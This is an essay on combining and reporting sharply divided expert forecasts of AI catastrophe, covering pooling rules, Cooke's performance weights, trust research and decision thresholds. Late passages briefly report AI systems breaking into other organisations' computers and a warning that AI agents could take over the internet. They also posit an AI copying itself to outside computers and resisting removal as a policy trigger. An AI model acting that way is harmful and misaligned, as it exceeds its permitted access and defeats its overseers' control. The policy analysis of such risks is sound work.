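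The best-known practical success came from the Good Judgment Project, whose researchers extremised the forecasts that won the US government's tournament. But AI Impacts notes that the organisers chose questions on which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. For rare events, 50% is the wrong place to push away from. Satopää and Ungar push away from the forecast that someone would make without any of the experts' information. If two experts share starting odds of *o*₀ and then find independent evidence, Tammet and colleagues' formula is

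pooled odds = *o*₁ × *o*₂ / *o*₀

Suppose both experts start at 1% and separate evidence leads each to 5%. Their combined forecast should be about 22%. Extremising away from 50% with *d* = 2 would instead turn their forecasts of 5% into 0.3%. Applied to forecasts of an AI catastrophe, this method would lower any estimate that was already below 50%, whatever the experts had learned.

Overconfidence is another reason for caution. Tammet and colleagues show that if two experts with independent evidence both double their log odds, the plain geometric mean of their odds is exactly right. If the experts more than double them, the analyst should pull the result back towards 50%, which *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls anti-extremising.

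For quantities and dates, an analyst can also average quantiles. If *Qᵢ*(*u*) is the value that expert *i* gives a probability *u* of not exceeding, the combined value is

*Q*(*u*) = [*Q*₁(*u*) + *Q*₂(*u*) + … + *Qₙ*(*u*)] / *n*

Averaging experts' central estimates makes sense if they differ only through random errors that will cancel out, but it makes little sense if the experts hold different theories. In the adversarial collaboration, one group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the other's was 2450. The average of the two is 2248, which fits neither group's view.

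Quantile averaging also leaves the experts' disagreement out of the combined range. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast what share of US working hours would involve help from generative AI in 2030. Murphy and colleagues report that the median of the experts' 25th percentiles was 9% and the median of their 75th percentiles was 28%. Taking medians leaves out the disagreement in the same way as averaging. The linear pool's 25th and 75th percentiles were 7.3% and 34.6%, a range about 44% wider.

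*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared pooling experts' whole distributions with combining only their medians, using 530 experts' judgments of 580 quantities with known values. Taking the median of the equally weighted pooled distribution was 46% better than combining the medians. This is a good reason to ask experts for ranges even when a client wants only a best guess.

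### Which rule fits the two groups

| Rule | Result for 20% and 0.12% |
|---|---|
| Linear pool | 10.1% |
| Median (midpoint of the two) | 10.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% |
| The same, extremised with *d* = 1.5 | 0.2% |
| Independent evidence, both starting from 1% | 2.9% |
| Independent evidence, both starting from 10% | 0.3% |

The last two rows are hard to defend here. The groups shared much of their evidence after exchanging arguments for eight weeks, and they never agreed on a starting point. If the sceptics' 0.12% were the shared starting point, and only the concerned group had found evidence, the formula would give 20%.

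The choice between the linear pool and the geometric mean depends mostly on how much to trust very small estimates. If the sceptics had said 0.012% instead of 0.12%, the linear pool would still be about 10%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.5%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, and seven people gave that answer in the 2022 tournament. The geometric mean is therefore most sensitive to very small estimates, which seem the least dependable because changing the question format and adding a few examples can alter them enormously.

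The linear pool seems the better fit. The groups' remaining disagreement was largely about which picture of the world is right, one in which change is slow or one in which more capable species displace others. That is more like the Cambridge question than the plumbers' inspections. But equal weights then mean giving each picture a 50% chance, and nothing in the experts' answers justifies that figure. A linear pool would match the geometric mean's 1.7% if the sceptics received 92% of the weight.

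### Inviting people as a form of weighting

Suppose a panel has 20 members, and everyone in a camp gives that camp's figure.

| Concerned members | Sceptics | Linear pool | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 5.1% | 0.12% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 11 | 9.1% | 0.12% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 11 | 9 | 11.1% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 15 | 5 | 15.0% | 20% | 6.2% |

Replacing two sceptics with two concerned members raises the median from 0.12% to 20%. The other rules' results change gradually, but they still depend on who is on the panel. The organiser therefore weights the views by choosing the members, even if the analyst later treats everyone equally.

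Dropouts also change how much weight each group gets. In the 2022 tournament, 51% of the specialists left early, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If 100 of each had started, 49 specialists and 81 superforecasters would have finished, so the superforecasters would have had more influence on the overall median.

Organisers can partly correct for differences between the experts they invite and those who respond. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, experts with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while employees of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the responses to resemble the invitation list, and the main results hardly changed. This is reassuring for the panel's early questions, which were about AI's progress and use, but results on extinction could be more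 sensitive to the weights because experts' views on it vary far more. Reweighting of this kind also cannot determine who should have been on the invitation list.

### Uncertainty within and between experts

The variance of a linear pool is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means, which is why pooling widened the ranges in the US surveys of 2020. Suppose we pick an expert at random and draw a value from that expert's distribution. The difference between the value and the pool's mean is the difference between the value and the expert's mean, plus the difference between the expert's mean and the pool's. When we square this sum and average it over all experts and values, the cross term vanishes because each expert's values average out to that expert's mean, leaving only the two variances.

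Murphy and colleagues split the variance this way for every question on which their experts gave ranges. The experts' own uncertainty made up 49% of the total variance, and disagreement between them made up 51%. The square root of 0.49 is 0.7, so an official who saw only a typical expert's range would see about 70% of the pool's standard deviation. The shares depend somewhat on the curves the researchers fitted to each expert's three percentiles.

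Expert disagreement can matter more in longer-range forecasts. In forecasts of working hours, it made up 35% of the pool's variance for 2025 and 47% for 2030, while the pool's standard deviation grew from 5.7 to 22 percentage points.

The same formula can be misleading for yes-or-no events. The variance of an event with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which for the pooled 10.1% is 0.090. The average variance within the two groups is 0.081, and the variance between them is 0.010. Disagreement therefore accounts for only 11% of the total, even though one group's estimate is more than 160 times the other's. Most of the variance comes from uncertainty about the outcome of a single event, which would remain even if everyone agreed on 10%. For rare events, the ratio between estimates is a much better measure of disagreement.

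### Cooke's performance weights

Equal weights ignore the possibility that some experts are better than others. The best-known alternative is Roger Cooke's Classical Model, developed in the late 1980s. Experts first answer calibration (or "seed") questions, whose answers the analyst knows but they do not. For each question, they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These percentiles divide the possible values into four ranges, which for a well-calibrated expert should contain about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

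Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. With *N* questions, *sₖ* is the share of true values that fell in bin *k* and *pₖ* is the share that should have. The analyst calculates

*T* = 2*N* × sum of *sₖ* ln(*sₖ* / *pₖ*)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large. The table shows three imaginary experts who each answer 20 questions.

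| Expert | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Overconfident | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Very overconfident | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions. The product is the expert's weight in a linear pool. Experts below a minimum calibration score get no weight, and the analyst chooses the minimum that gives the pool its best score on the calibration questions.

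An expert's weight usually depends mostly on calibration. The very overconfident expert missed four more values than the overconfident one and has a calibration score about 750 times lower. But within the three real panels that Calleo studied in detail, information scores differed by a factor of at most about six. Cooke's method can therefore give nearly all the weight to one person. In a panel of 15 experts on political violence, one received 98% of the weight despite a calibration score below 0.001.

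The early evidence for Cooke's method is weaker than it looks. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but the comparison used the method's own score and the same questions that had set the weights, so it was almost bound to favour Cooke's weights.

A fairer test sets the weights using some of the calibration questions and scores the pooled answer on the rest. *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, an article in the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that such tests on 62 studies favoured performance weights. In the 2020 comparison by Cooke and colleagues, performance weights did 65% better than combining the experts' medians, and equal weights did 46% better. More than two-thirds of the gain therefore came from pooling the experts' distributions,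 which requires no calibration questions.

Critics object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. An expert who knew nothing could earn a perfect score on 20 questions by giving extremely wide ranges on 18 of them, with medians far too high on nine and far too low on the other nine, and deliberately setting one of the last two ranges too high and the other too low. The information score penalises wide ranges, but much less than the calibration score penalises overconfidence.

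Another objection is that panels answer too few calibration questions. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), the psychologists Bolger and Rowe think that ten questions are too few to show whether someone is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between calibrations would take 1,546 judgments. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested the effect of adding questions, using a panel of language models taking an exam. With five calibration questions per subject, Cooke's weights gave 85.9% accuracy and a simpler scheme gave 86.5%. With fifty, Cooke's weights were more accurate, at 87.4% compared with 86.8%.

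The questions also need to be largely unrelated. Eight of the 21 calibration questions for the political violence panel asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. A worldwide surge would have pushed up all eight answers and made a careful expert look incompetent. In Calleo's simulations, related questions caused up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts to fail a test that only 5% should fail. Across three real panels, 18 to 21 questions provided about as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. Related questions can also weaken the fairer tests, because the same surprises affect both the questions held back and those used to set the weights. Still, the method's harshness did not make the pooled answers worse in the simulations, since most of the experts it penalised really were badly calibrated.

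### Could performance weights work for AI risk?

Performance weighting needs enough calibration questions, mostly unrelated to one another, and skill at answering them must carry over to the question that matters. An organiser could probably meet these conditions within a few years for benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue or the number of cyberattacks. The organiser would have to leave out questions that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel settles using its own members' later answers, because an expert could do well on those by sharing the panel's mistakes. Publishing the equally weighted result alongside would also be sensible, because performance weights did not significantly help McAndrew and Reich in 2020.

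The conditions fail badly for an AI catastrophe, as a simple alternative to Cooke's formula shows. This alternative multiplies each group's weight by the probability the group gave to each outcome that later occurred. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four AI results, by factors of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the results were independent, the experts should get 65 times the superforecasters' weight. If all four depended on one belief about how fast language models would improve, the experts should get only about three times the weight. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and accuracy in the tournament showed no link with beliefs about catastrophe.

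Reputation is a poor basis for weighting experts' forecasts. Cooke wrote in Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. For estimates of catastrophe, giving each distinct view equal weight is easier to defend than basing weights on any available record.

### Experts who share sources

Twenty experts who have read the same papers and talked to the same colleagues do not provide twenty separate pieces of evidence. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, *n* experts are worth

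effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys, and Calleo uses a version of it for calibration questions. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 experts are worth 1.9 independent ones and 100 are worth 1.98. No number of them can ever be worth more than two.

A linear pool does not account for the correlation between experts' errors, ρ, so adding ten more people from one camp greatly increases the camp's weight while adding very little evidence. Combining answers within each camp first, and then combining the camps, partly corrects this. Nobody can measure ρ for AI catastrophe, because that would require knowing the experts' errors, but organisers can ask which arguments, papers and people each estimate relies on. Experts who cite the same argument should together get much less weight than the same number of independent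 experts.

Agreement within a panel is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. Ramdowar's *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) examined 928 investment forecasts from seven AI advisers, all using Google's Gemini models. The advisers tended to agree about investments that were easy to forecast. Their average error was 10.3 percentage points on the quarter of forecasts where they disagreed least and 21.1 where they disagreed most. Predicting no price change was about as accurate, with errors of 9.9 and 21.2 points on the same forecasts. Ramdowar works for the company that produces the forecasts, which makes this unflattering result more believable.

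Averaging the advisers' forecasts also made agreement appear to improve accuracy. When at least six of the seven advisers expected a price to move in the same direction, the direction of their average forecast was right 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. Using the most common direction instead of the average raised the 44% to 54%, and the advantage disappeared.

### Scoring people by others' answers

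Some methods are meant to identify knowledgeable people before the outcome is known. In one, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, people answer a question and predict how others will answer it. The analyst picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 60% of a crowd answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average people predicted that 75% would. "No" is then more popular than predicted, and it is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. The method works when an informed minority knows both the answer and the mistake that most people will make.

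The disagreement over AI does not have that structure. After eight weeks, each group could describe the other's case well. If both groups correctly predict a 50-50 split, neither answer is more popular than expected, and the method can't choose between them.

Another method is to pay forecasters for predicting the median answer of a separate group of skilled people. This gives them a reason to think carefully about questions that nobody will settle for decades, but also a reason to copy the group's known opinions. Someone paid in late February 2020 to predict the superforecasters' answer about WHO's case count would have done best by repeating their 3%, even if they were sure the superforecasters were wrong. The method can show whether participants understand a field's opinions, but not whether those opinions are true.

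### When to leave the answers uncombined

An analyst can check whether a single number is safe to rely on by calculating it with several reasonable rules. If the results all fall on the same side of the level at which the government would act, the choice of rule hardly matters. The figures of 10.1% and 1.7% are both above a threshold of 0.5%, but they fall on opposite sides of a 5% threshold. When the results disagree in this way, the analyst should give each camp's figure, the number of people behind it and the range of results.

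No rule can meaningfully combine answers to different questions. For example, averaging an estimate of extinction within ten years with an estimate of a takeover by 2100 gives a meaningless number, as does averaging forecasts that assume different policies. The analyst should list such estimates separately, with their definitions.

Averaging experts' single best guesses of quantities such as deaths or financial losses can be unreliable. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that the errors in experts' best guesses appear to be very fat-tailed, with a few enormous misses. The average may therefore never stabilise, however many experts an organiser adds. For some fat-tailed distributions, the average of a thousand guesses is as erratic as one guess. An organiser can instead pool the experts' full probability distributions and report the chances of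 exceeding several thresholds, which are much more stable and usually more useful.

When experts disagree about how AI will affect the world, separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress show more about why they disagree than a single overall forecast does. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how soon it would arrive.

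However, the analyst should combine each expert's own answers before pooling across experts, rather than pool each part separately and multiply the results. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress an 80% chance and catastrophe a 20% chance if it happens, while another gives 20% and 1%. If catastrophe requires rapid progress, their overall estimates are 16% and 0.2%, which average 8.1%. Averaging each part first gives 50% and 10.5%, which multiply to 5.3%. This figure is lower because averaging each part first loses the link between the two answers: the expert who thinks rapid progress more likely also thinks it more dangerous.

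## How should a sharp split be reported and acted on?

An analyst who doesn't combine the experts' answers still has to describe the split to ministers and the public. Advisers often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Experiments suggest that giving a numerical range usually does little harm to trust, but that open disagreement between experts often lowers it.

### Ranges, words and open disagreement

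Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows the groups' average ratings of uncertainty and trust, with higher numbers meaning more of each.

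| | Estimate only | Estimate and range | Estimate and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations. The range lowered it by only 0.17, which was not statistically significant. The sentence also slightly lowered trust in the writers, but not in a second experiment.

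A vague sentence may do more damage because readers can't tell how large the error could be. But readers don't seem to pay much attention to the width of a range either. In the second experiment, they did not see a number as significantly more uncertain when its range was four times as wide. Without context, people may not know whether a range is wide or narrow.

These results apply only loosely to AI risk, because the texts were about present or past facts and the unemployment range extended only 5% either side of the estimate. Forecasts may be harder to present with a range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) describes a COVID-19 study in which people who saw a range for future deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number.

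Disagreement between experts is a bigger problem. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) reviews research on three kinds of uncertainty: gaps in knowledge, numerical error and disagreement. It finds that people often react badly to disagreement. In one experiment, conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer reduced trust in scientists. The effect was stronger when researchers or findings disagreed than when a single source changed its advice.

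*The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) describes three small experiments, with 320 people in total, in which a scientist made a claim and someone else objected. Participants trusted the scientist more when the objector lacked relevant expertise. A report on a split should therefore state what each side knows about the subject, or readers may give an uninformed objection the same weight as an informed one.

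Hiding a split can also damage trust. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a trial in which people read how effective a COVID-19 vaccine was and then learned that it worked less well than they had been told. Trust in the government's representative generally fell, but less among those whose first message had admitted uncertainty. The reviewers know of no research on the effect of repeating such messages over time, as advisers on AI would have to do.

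Some loss of trust is also reasonable. If two groups of experts differ 160-fold, a reader should be less confident in either group, so advisers shouldn't choose a format only because it keeps trust high.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, notes that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low but worries about more capable ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, whereas a very similar post about a resignation from OpenAI in 2024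 had 6.1 million.

Some outlets repeated Hubinger's estimate accurately, but others changed it. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept both the number and the ten-year period. Maxwell added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that was not in the post. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summarised three researchers' posts as a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Chen's (2026) headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date. Shendruk, who was criticising the estimate, quoted it correctly but then restated it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030".

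The change of date matters because, if the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about 4.4% by the end of 2030. At that same constant rate, a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over ten years, more than twice what Hubinger's figure implies. Hubinger probably puts even less of the risk in the early years, since the worry is about systems that don't exist yet.

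The confusion probably came from the word "decade", because "the end of the decade" and "within the next decade" sound alike but are about six years apart. "Before September 2036" would have been harder to misquote.

Wright (2026), in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, points out that Hubinger had previously put the "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%. That figure had no stated deadline and may have covered more than extinction, so one person could hold both that view and the newer one, even though the difference looks like a dramatic change of mind.

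### Should Hubinger have given a number?

Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that a percentage from someone with Hubinger's job title sounds like an expert measurement. Nobody has past cases or a tested theory to base such a number on, so Gold wants researchers to explain the dangers without one.

Dropping the number would not have solved the problem, because Coxon's post contained no probability and Chen's headline attributed one to Coxon anyway. Words can also be too vague to act on. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. Some readers will take "meaningful" to mean 1% and others 30%.

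Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, accepts much of the critics' case. Most percentages that people meet, such as the chance of rain or of surviving surgery, come from a known method, so people assume that an expert's percentage about AI does too. Valentine suggests four alternatives, all with drawbacks:

- A full explanation of how uncertain the number is rarely survives being quoted.
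- A phrase such as "a small but serious chance" loses the estimate.
- The median from a survey is accurate but isn't the speaker's own view.
- Refusing to give a number conveys very little.

Other critics want more than a probability. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what outcomes could be "similarly bad" to extinction, a phrase another Anthropic researcher had used. Harford tells of a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't consider whether people would want mainframes or laptops. The forecast could have been perfectly accurate and still useless for planning. Similarly, a government can't work out which safeguard to pay for just from a 10% chance of extinction.

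Critics also accused the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their value before selling shares to the public. Coxon replied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the resignation came before any equity had vested. This is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but a sincere forecast can still be wrong. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, points out that Coxon is well placed to report what people at these companies believe, but has no special expertise in how a war between humans and machines would go. VandeHei and Allen reply that ignoring insiders would be reckless because they have seen models that the public hasn't. That access adds weight to insiders' views on AI's abilities, but adds less to their views on whether everyone would die.

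The autumn's best-known exchange of open letters similarly confuses AI's abilities with its danger. The blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker (2026) disputes that forecast in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that Pinker, a psychologist, doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would keep improving much, and was wrong each time. That is a fair reason to distrust Pinker's forecasts of AI's abilities, but forecasters' accuracy about AI's abilities has so far shown no link with their beliefs about catastrophe.

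### Four ways to present the same split

An adviser could report the adversarial collaboration's final medians of 20% and 0.12% in several ways.

| Format | What the adviser might write | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus statement | All participants agree that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Hides the split |
| Median with a range | The midpoint is 10.1%, and the groups' medians are 0.12% and 20% | Neither group holds the middle figure |
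| Named camps with reasons | The concerned group gives 20%, because more capable species have displaced others; the sceptics give 0.12%, because the world usually changes slowly | Takes longer to read |
| Climate panel's language | Low confidence, with limited evidence and low agreement | Gives no probability |

A consensus statement is the easiest kind of report to quote, but it can leave out a lot, as SAGE's minutes showed. It also may not increase trust. Gretton and Mastroianni cite a study in which stronger agreement among experts increased support for a policy among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who didn't, possibly because they suspected collusion.

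The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses two scales. One describes confidence, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. The other assigns words to probability ranges, such as "unlikely" for 0–33% and "exceptionally unlikely" for 0–1%. The confidence scale would help in reporting AI risk, because it separates "we think the risk is 10%" from "we have little idea what the risk is".

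The IPCC's probability scale would work badly for AI catastrophes. The concerned group's 20% would count as "unlikely", which sounds too reassuring when the risk is the end of civilisation, and "exceptionally unlikely" covers both 0.9% and one in a billion. Experiments have also found that readers take the IPCC's "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than the panel intends, and that printing the percentages beside the words helps.

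When a split is this wide, it seems best to report the named camps first, followed by a confidence rating and any pooled figure. The adviser should also explain that the organisers deliberately recruited equal numbers from each camp, or readers may think experts as a whole are evenly divided.

### How the two international panels handle disagreement

The International AI Safety Report comes from about 100 experts led by deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and has the support of some 30 countries. Its first full edition, in January 2025, described three views on whether people could lose control of AI within several years. Some experts considered this implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The second edition, in February 2026, also described disagreement among experts about this risk.

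This is much more open than a consensus statement, and the writers have the final say over the text, whereas governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line. But the 2025 summary did not state how many experts held each view or what probabilities they had in mind. One expert may call a 2% risk "implausible", while another may call the same risk modest but worth attention. A short anonymous survey asking contributors for the probability of a defined event by a set date would show how much of the split is real disagreement rather than a difference in wording.

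The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly summary for governments that is meant to inform policy without recommending it. The founding resolution mainly covers membership and the reporting schedule, rather than how to record dissent. The panel would do well to publish rules for this, because members from very different countries will often disagree, and a short yearly summary makes it tempting to include only what everyone accepts.

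### When the split changes the decision

Governments don't have to settle every disagreement before acting. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that has a probability *p*. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *p* × *L*, so the precaution is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / *L*

The table applies this to a loss of $100 trillion.

| Cost of the precaution | Threshold *C*/*L* | Concerned group (20%) | Sceptics (0.12%) |
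|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.05% | In favour | In favour |
| $1 trillion | 1% | In favour | Against |
| $30 trillion | 30% | Against | Against |

Whichever group is right, the first precaution is worth taking and the last is not, so the government has to decide whom to believe only for the middle one. An adviser could therefore begin by sorting the proposed precautions into these three kinds, which might show that much of the public argument about percentages doesn't affect the next decision.

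However, the sorting depends on how well each precaution works. If the $50 billion precaution reduced the risk by only a tenth, its threshold would rise to 0.5%, and the sceptics would reject it. Experts who estimate the risk should therefore also estimate how much each precaution would reduce it.

The threshold for acting also depends on the size of the loss. Benthall observes that the largest possible loss includes every human life until the sun burns out. With a loss that large, the threshold is close to zero, and even the sceptics' 0.12% would justify almost any expense. Gowers, a mathematician who isn't sure how worried to be, makes a more modest argument in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), calculating that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. This is right if the cut is 0.1 percentage points,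 for example from 10% to 9.9%. Cutting a 10% risk by 0.1% of itself would save only about 800,000.

Such arguments can support useful research, but supporters of almost any project can claim that it reduces the risk by a tiny amount. A government that accepted every such claim would have no way to choose between projects, some of which might make things worse. Governments should ask for evidence that a precaution works before multiplying its effect by billions of lives.

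For the disputed precautions, one option is to choose the action whose worst possible mistake is smaller, a rule economists call minimax regret. If the sceptics are right, taking a precaution with a 1% threshold wastes 0.88% of the loss, which is its cost minus the small risk it removes. If the concerned group is right, skipping it forgoes a net benefit of 19% of the loss, so the rule favours taking it. At a 15% threshold, taking the precaution by mistake wastes 14.88% of the loss and skipping it by mistake forgoes 5%, so the rule favours doing nothing.

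This rule implicitly trusts both groups equally. Its advice changes at a threshold of 10.06%, exactly halfway between the two groups' estimates, so it always gives the same advice as a linear pool with equal weights. A minister who uses it should be as ready to defend that equal weighting as one who averages the estimates openly. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restricting people's freedom on the basis of contested probabilities is also strongest here, because one side does not accept that the precaution is worth taking.

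### Waiting for better information

Waiting can be worthwhile if the government will learn something that could change its decision. Suppose a precaution costs 8% of the loss it would prevent, so it is worth taking when the risk is above 8%. If each group is equally likely to be right, the pooled risk is about 10%, and the government should act now. But suppose a one-year study would show which group is right. If the sceptics are right, the government avoids the expense and accepts a 0.12% risk. If the concerned group is right, it pays the 8% a year later. The average cost of waiting is 4.06% of the loss, about half the cost of acting now.

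That assumes the danger can still be prevented in a year. If 39% of it could no longer be prevented by then, the saving would disappear. A real study would also be much less conclusive. Even one of the adversarial collaboration's best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap on average, so a government should rarely postpone a precaution just because more research is coming.

Delay does the most harm when growth is fast, as it was in March 2020. A measure of AI ability that doubles every four months grows much more slowly than infections did, but it still rises eightfold during a one-year study. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

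### Reversible steps and triggers

When the government can't wait, it can choose steps that it can undo. For example, it can end a three-month delay to a model's release at any time, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. If the two groups are equally credible, this is a good reason to delay the release. The delay can also do irreversible harm, though, if the model would have helped doctors save patients in those three months.

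A government can also agree in advance on a trigger, a finding that will automatically lead to a stated action. The intensive-care thresholds in Report 9 were triggers. The 2025 International AI Safety Report noted that some companies and governments have similar plans for AI, and that these may reduce the dilemma between acting on weak evidence and waiting too long.

Triggers are useful in a split because the two sides can agree on a response without agreeing on how likely it is to be needed. A trigger has to be a finding strong enough to change the sceptics' minds. To raise their estimate from 0.12% to a 1% threshold, the finding would have to be about eight times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. An AI system that copied itself to outside computers and resisted removal might qualify, but another high benchmark score probably would not. The concerned group may reply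 that such strong evidence could come too late.

That objection affects where to set the trigger. In March 2020, infections could grow 19-fold before a new measure showed any effect. If intensive-care cases grew at the same rate, the government would have to act when the wards were about 5% full to keep them from overflowing. If an AI ability doubles every four months and a new rule takes a year to introduce, the trigger should be no more than an eighth of the dangerous level. Since nobody knows what that level is, the trigger should probably be lower still.

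The details of a trigger also need to be settled beforehand. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* says that customers and policymakers need to know which findings would make Anthropic slow down, and who checks its judgment. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. ABC News reports that some observers found the OpenAI and Anthropic cases less alarming because people had disabled some of the guardrails. A good trigger would specify whether such cases count, so that companies and their critics wouldn't have to argue about it afterwards.

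Caution also has downsides, as the delayed cancer treatment of 2020 showed. Slowing AI could hurt the public as well as AI companies by delaying new medicines, and a country that slows down alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an agreement to slow the race could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. As Harford argues, frequent warnings can also take attention from other dangers, including nuclear war and the next pandemic.

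These costs are a reason to give restrictions an end date as well as a trigger. If a restriction lapses after a year unless the government renews it, those who want to keep it have to show that the evidence still supports it. Sceptics then have less to fear from a precaution that proves unnecessary, and may be more willing to accept one early.
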